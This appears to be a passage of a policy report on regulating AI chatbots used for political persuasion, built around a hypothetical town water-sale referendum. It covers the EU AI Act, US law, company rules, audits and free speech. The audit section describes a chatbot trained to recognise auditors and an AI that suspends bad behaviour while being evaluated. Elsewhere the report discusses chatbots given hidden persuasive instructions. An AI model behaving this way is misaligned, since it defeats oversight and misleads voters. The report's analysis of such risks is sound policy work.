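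People also disagree about who lost most from the withdrawal. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* argues that it helped Germany's far right. In the three months before the 2025 federal election, parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online ads. The AfD accounted for 2.75 percent of political spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD. Izdebski, a Polish expert quoted by Pulse-Z, expects small parties and grassroots groups to suffer most because they lack other ways to reach voters. In Hungary, EDMO's *The Houdini Ads* argued that the ruling party had the most to lose because it had relied so heavily on political advertising.

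Hungary's ruling party lost after 16 years in power, but that doesn't prove EDMO right. Spending shares measure how much advertising each party gave up, not how many votes it lost as a result. Campaign advertisements usually have small effects, so losing them should have a small effect too.

The result is mixed for someone who avoids social media. Her neighbors probably see fewer open advertisements, but some now see disguised ones, which are harder for journalists and opponents to answer.

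### What a regulator would have to prove under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has prohibited harmful manipulation since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. If the water town were in Europe, a regulator would have to show that the buyer's chatbot used a manipulative or deceptive technique, that this distorted people's decisions or was meant to, and that significant harm was likely. The regulator would also have to show a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm, which would be hard for a referendum because the ballot is secret. The Commission's guidelines make this somewhat easier because the test is whether a technique would probably impair an average member of the targeted group, so the regulator wouldn't need to find the individual voters who switched.

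The harm requirement would be another obstacle. The guidelines mention physical, psychological and financial harm, and say the effect on individuals must be significant in every case. A water bill that rises by $200 a year may not qualify, even if the town as a whole loses more than a million dollars. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives political targeting as an example of a practice that could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm in the Act's sense.

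A chatbot that gave accurate, one-sided arguments and explained its purpose would almost certainly be legal. According to DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines describe lawful persuasion as appealing to reason and emotions while also explaining the system's objectives and how it works. A chatbot with hidden instructions doesn't fit that description, but to show that it was illegal, the regulator would still have to prove significant harm.

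Even so, the prohibition suits people who opt out in three ways. It counts harm to people who never used the system, lets anyone affected complain to a national authority, and covers open-source systems, which are exempt from many of the Act's other rules. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, the guidelines recommend reading the prohibition narrowly.

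The Act also lists AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum as "high-risk", a less noticed provision that may matter more for elections. Makers of these systems must assess risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in June the European Parliament adopted an amending law, and the deadline for most systems on the high-risk list is now December 2, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only given itself more time.

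Since August 2, 2026, the Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Since December 2, companies have also had to mark AI-generated output, according to BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*. People who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest must label it unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign could avoid that label by having a volunteer review its posts and taking editorial responsibility for them. Plain labels barely reduced persuasion in experiments, so the main benefit is that people can tell when they are talking to a machine and leave if they want to.

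Enforcement of the EU AI Act has only just begun. In August the European Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On September 1 it asked more than 30 companies for information on safety, security and copyright (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The first test of enforcement concerns incidents at AI labs (Euronews, 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). No public case seems to have tested the Act's prohibition on manipulation.

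The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models should assess before release. Voters don't have to prove anything under this approach, which relies on companies testing their own products.

### Disclosure and consumer protection in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so most of its rules on AI in campaigns come from the states. A California law that took effect in 2019 makes it illegal to mislead people online into thinking a bot is human in order to influence their vote or sell them something. A campaign can comply by disclosing that it is using a bot. It doesn't have to disclose what the bot is meant to achieve, although that was the information that made people harder to persuade.

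More than 20 states have laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) in elections. These laws deal mainly with fabricated scenes, such as a candidate appearing to say something she never said. They usually would not cover a chatbot that carefully selects its facts during a 15-minute conversation about water prices. Some of these laws have also faced constitutional challenges. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election media because it probably violated free speech.

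The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices in commerce. If a company's chatbot recommended a kitchen filter and hid that the manufacturer had paid for it to do so, the FTC would have a straightforward case.

The law's definition of an unfair practice is relevant to opting out because it requires a regulator to ask whether people could have protected themselves. The practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. But a vote isn't a purchase, and the voter isn't a customer of the campaign or the chatbot company, so the FTC could do little about the referendum itself. It might have a case if a company advertised its chatbot as politically neutral while secretly instructing it to support the sale, since that would be a false statement about a product.

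### Rules that companies set for themselves

Companies can also limit what their customers do with their models. In 2025, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic dropped a similar general prohibition that September, saying it wanted to allow legitimate political discussion. It kept narrower rules against deceiving or targeting voters.

An AI company's rule against political persuasion can protect people who have never heard of the company. If a chatbot's supplier refuses to let buyers use it for political persuasion, neither a voter nor the voter's neighbors will receive such messages from it. The company can also act within days, and US free speech law doesn't prevent such a rule, because that law restricts the government.

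But the company can change the rule just as quickly. The company also decides whether a customer has broken the rule, and the customer can switch to a competitor or run an open model. A rule for customers also doesn't restrain the company's owners, who could change its chatbot's instructions. Burtell and Woodside point out that restricting only commercial users could shift persuasive power toward governments and criminals.

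### Asking a chatbot the same questions every month

Hidden persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so an outside audit could detect it. Velez and colleagues add that to persuade people more, a company would have to raise a subject more often or argue more forcefully, which would make the effort easier to detect. In their experiment, users rated whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them. An openly persuasive conversation scored 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral one, while the hidden version scored only slightly higher than an ordinary chatbot. A chatbot that pushed users left or right on many subjects would give auditors more answers to compare.

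A simple audit could work like this. Every month an auditor sends a chatbot the same questions about the water sale from new accounts. People who don't know which month an answer comes from then judge whether it favors the sale. Suppose that half of the answers normally do. For a yes-or-no measure like this one, the rule of thumb for sample size gives

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (change)²

Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent takes about 400 answers a month, which is easy to automate. Detecting a rise from 50 to 52 percent takes 10,000. An ordinary user who asks two questions would not notice either change. If the auditor tracks 100 subjects and uses the usual 5 percent threshold, there will be about five false alarms each month, so the auditor needs to check any alarm with a second round of questions.

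This audit would have missed the chatbot that Velez and colleagues built. It argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, and the researchers randomly chose which side it took with people who had no opinion. Its answers to new accounts would therefore have favored each side about equally. To catch it, an auditor would have to express an opinion from each account before asking any questions. The auditor would also have to ask about basic income or something close to it, because the chatbot mentioned the subject in only about 3.4 percent of the treatment group's conversations.

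A company could also train its chatbot to recognize auditors and behave well with them. The European Commission's guidelines describe a similar case, in which an AI system learns to detect when it is being evaluated and suspends its bad behavior until the evaluation ends. Auditors could respond by collecting real conversations from volunteers, but this would be slower and raise privacy problems.

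Audits also have limits unrelated to concealment. An audit that looks for change won't find a bias that has been there from the start. Some changes have innocent causes, such as a new report showing that private owners have raised water prices elsewhere. An auditor also can't examine a campaign's own texting system unless residents pass on its messages.

Auditing is one of the few remedies that could work against a hidden sponsor without a complaint. It doesn't stop persuasion by itself, so it helps the voter only if users leave, the company backs down or a regulator acts before the referendum.

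### Free speech

US courts treat spending on political speech as close to speech itself. Lewis cites *Citizens United* (2010), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on companies' independent election spending. *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) is closer to the water referendum, because there the Court overturned a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending on most referendums. If the town tried to keep the buyer out of the campaign, the buyer would rely on that decision.

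The residents have a right to hear the case for the sale, even from a company that will profit from it, and many of them may find a chatbot the easiest way to ask questions. If a government could ban arguments for being too persuasive, it could ban the best arguments against itself. And because AI is most persuasive when it supplies many facts, a limit on its persuasiveness could easily become a limit on how much information it may give.

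It is less clear whether a chatbot's own words count as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, ruling early in a lawsuit against a chatbot company, declined to hold that they do. But a campaign that writes a chatbot's instructions can argue that the chatbot is delivering the campaign's message, as a leaflet would.

Rules about conduct are more likely to survive a court challenge than rules about content. They might require a campaign to say who paid for a message, or forbid it to present a machine as a neighbor. In 2020 political consultants asked the Supreme Court to overturn the federal ban on robocalls to cell phones, which kept them from making political calls. The Court struck down an exception for collecting government debts but left the ban in place. A law requiring consent before an AI system texts anyone would resemble that ban if it applied equally to all senders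 and subjects.

Disclosure rules also have fairly strong constitutional support. In *Citizens United* the Court upheld them for political advertising by eight votes to one. But in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it sided with a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax before a local referendum. A rule that forced every resident to declare any use of AI in writing a leaflet might fail for the same reason, so a disclosure law would be safer if it covered only paid campaigns.

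### Who decides what counts as manipulation

People in power have an interest in calling their opponents' persuasion manipulative. During the Hungarian election, for example, the government was responsible for setting up the national authority that would enforce the EU's rules, and pro-government networks placed many of the disguised advertisements. An authority loyal to the government could have ignored those advertisements and pursued the opposition's.

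Even a neutral rule can favor established parties. The Norwegian pensioners' party went to court because larger parties dominated ordinary television coverage and paid commercials were its only way to get on television. A town council that backed the sale could similarly argue for it on official websites while limiting how new residents' groups used AI.

Large companies can gain from regulation too. If every campaign chatbot needs an audit, a risk assessment and seven years of records, a big supplier can spread the cost over thousands of customers, but a volunteer who sets up an open model for a residents' group can't.

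Rules about conduct reduce the danger because officials don't have to decide which side is right or which arguments are fair. Officials can fairly easily check whether campaigns named their sponsors, kept their messages on file and stopped texting people who asked them to stop. Publishing the chatbot's instructions and messages would also let opponents, rather than officials, find the false claims.

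This doesn't remove the danger, because somebody still has to decide which messages are political. Pulse-Z notes that campaigns on climate or public health may count as political advertising under the EU's regulation. It is also unclear where anti-distortion rules should stop. Ó Fathaigh observes that rich newspaper owners may distort debate more than broadcast commercials do, and that the reasoning in the Animal Defenders case could even support a ban on newspaper editorials during elections. A rule for campaign chatbots should therefore specify which systems and payments it covers.

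### Losing persuasion that helps people

A broad ban would also stop AI from talking people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that answered their specific evidence. The participants' belief fell by about 20 percent on average and remained lower two months later. Across nine trials of this kind, the average reduction was 0.45 standard deviations, according to research cited by Velez and colleagues, which is larger than the effect they found for their own open conversation about basic income. People who never use a chatbot would also lose out, since they benefit when their neighbors give up a false belief.

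Some remedies would lose more of this than others. Suppose chatbots leave 300 of the town's residents with a false belief and talk 200 others out of one.

| Rule | False beliefs prevented | Corrections lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all AI persuasion | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Disclosure that halves all persuasion | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Ban on false claims that stops two thirds of false beliefs and a tenth of corrections | 200 | 20 | 180 |

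The third rule does best here, but it requires someone to judge what is false, and that is the power critics least want to give officials. If chatbots corrected 300 residents and misled only 200, the first two rules would leave the town with more false beliefs than having no rule.

Disclosure might work better than assumed in the table. A chatbot that corrects conspiracy theories can state its purpose openly, and people may object less to that purpose than to a campaign's wish to sell the water company. But in experiments, true warnings about political bias made people resist accurate corrections.

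### Which of the three conditions each remedy repairs

The table shows how far each remedy would help where opting out falls short.

| Remedy | Avoiding exposure | Influence through others | Results of others' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to stop campaign texts | Helps | No effect | Almost no effect |
| Notice that a chatbot is an AI | Helps | Little effect | Little effect |
| Notice of sponsor, aim and instructions | Helps | Helps | Helps |
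| Consent before an AI texts anyone | Helps most | Helps if few agree | Helps if few agree |
| Ban on paid political broadcasts | Helps on television and radio | Helps unless campaigns move elsewhere | Helps unless campaigns move elsewhere |
| AI Act's prohibition on manipulation | Helps in extreme cases | Helps in extreme cases | Helps in extreme cases |
| Company rules against campaigning | Helps until campaigns switch supplier | Helps until campaigns switch supplier | Helps until campaigns switch supplier |
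| Outside audits | No direct effect | Helps if someone acts | Helps if someone acts |
| Limit on paid AI conversations | Helps somewhat | Helps | Helps |

Suppose the sale would get 4,940 of 10,000 votes without AI, and the buyer's chatbot talks to 2,000 residents and persuades one in twenty to switch from no to yes. That adds 100 votes, and the sale passes with 5,040. If 200 residents ask for the texts to stop and the chatbot moves on to 200 others who are equally persuadable, the result is the same. If a notice disclosing the chatbot's sponsor, aim and instructions halves its effect, the sale gets 4,990 votes and fails. If the chatbot is limited to 500 conversations, the sale gets 4,965 votes and also fails.

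The effect of a consent rule is harder to predict. Suppose 18 percent of the voters asked agree, about the share of advertising that Apple's rule left trackable. If the campaign asks only the original 2,000, 360 agree, the chatbot wins 18 votes, and the sale fails. But if the campaign can cheaply ask all 10,000 voters, 1,800 agree, the chatbot wins 90 votes, and the sale passes with 5,030. The rule works much better if asking for consent costs the campaign something.

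The limit on conversations is the surest of these remedies in the example, and it also lowers the chance that the chatbot talks to the voter's brother-in-law from 20 percent to 5 percent. In the United States, though, it would probably be the hardest to defend in court, because the Supreme Court has treated limits on campaign spending as limits on speech since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976. A notice stating who is paying and the chatbot's purpose would protect the voter less, but it would be much more likely to survive a court challenge.
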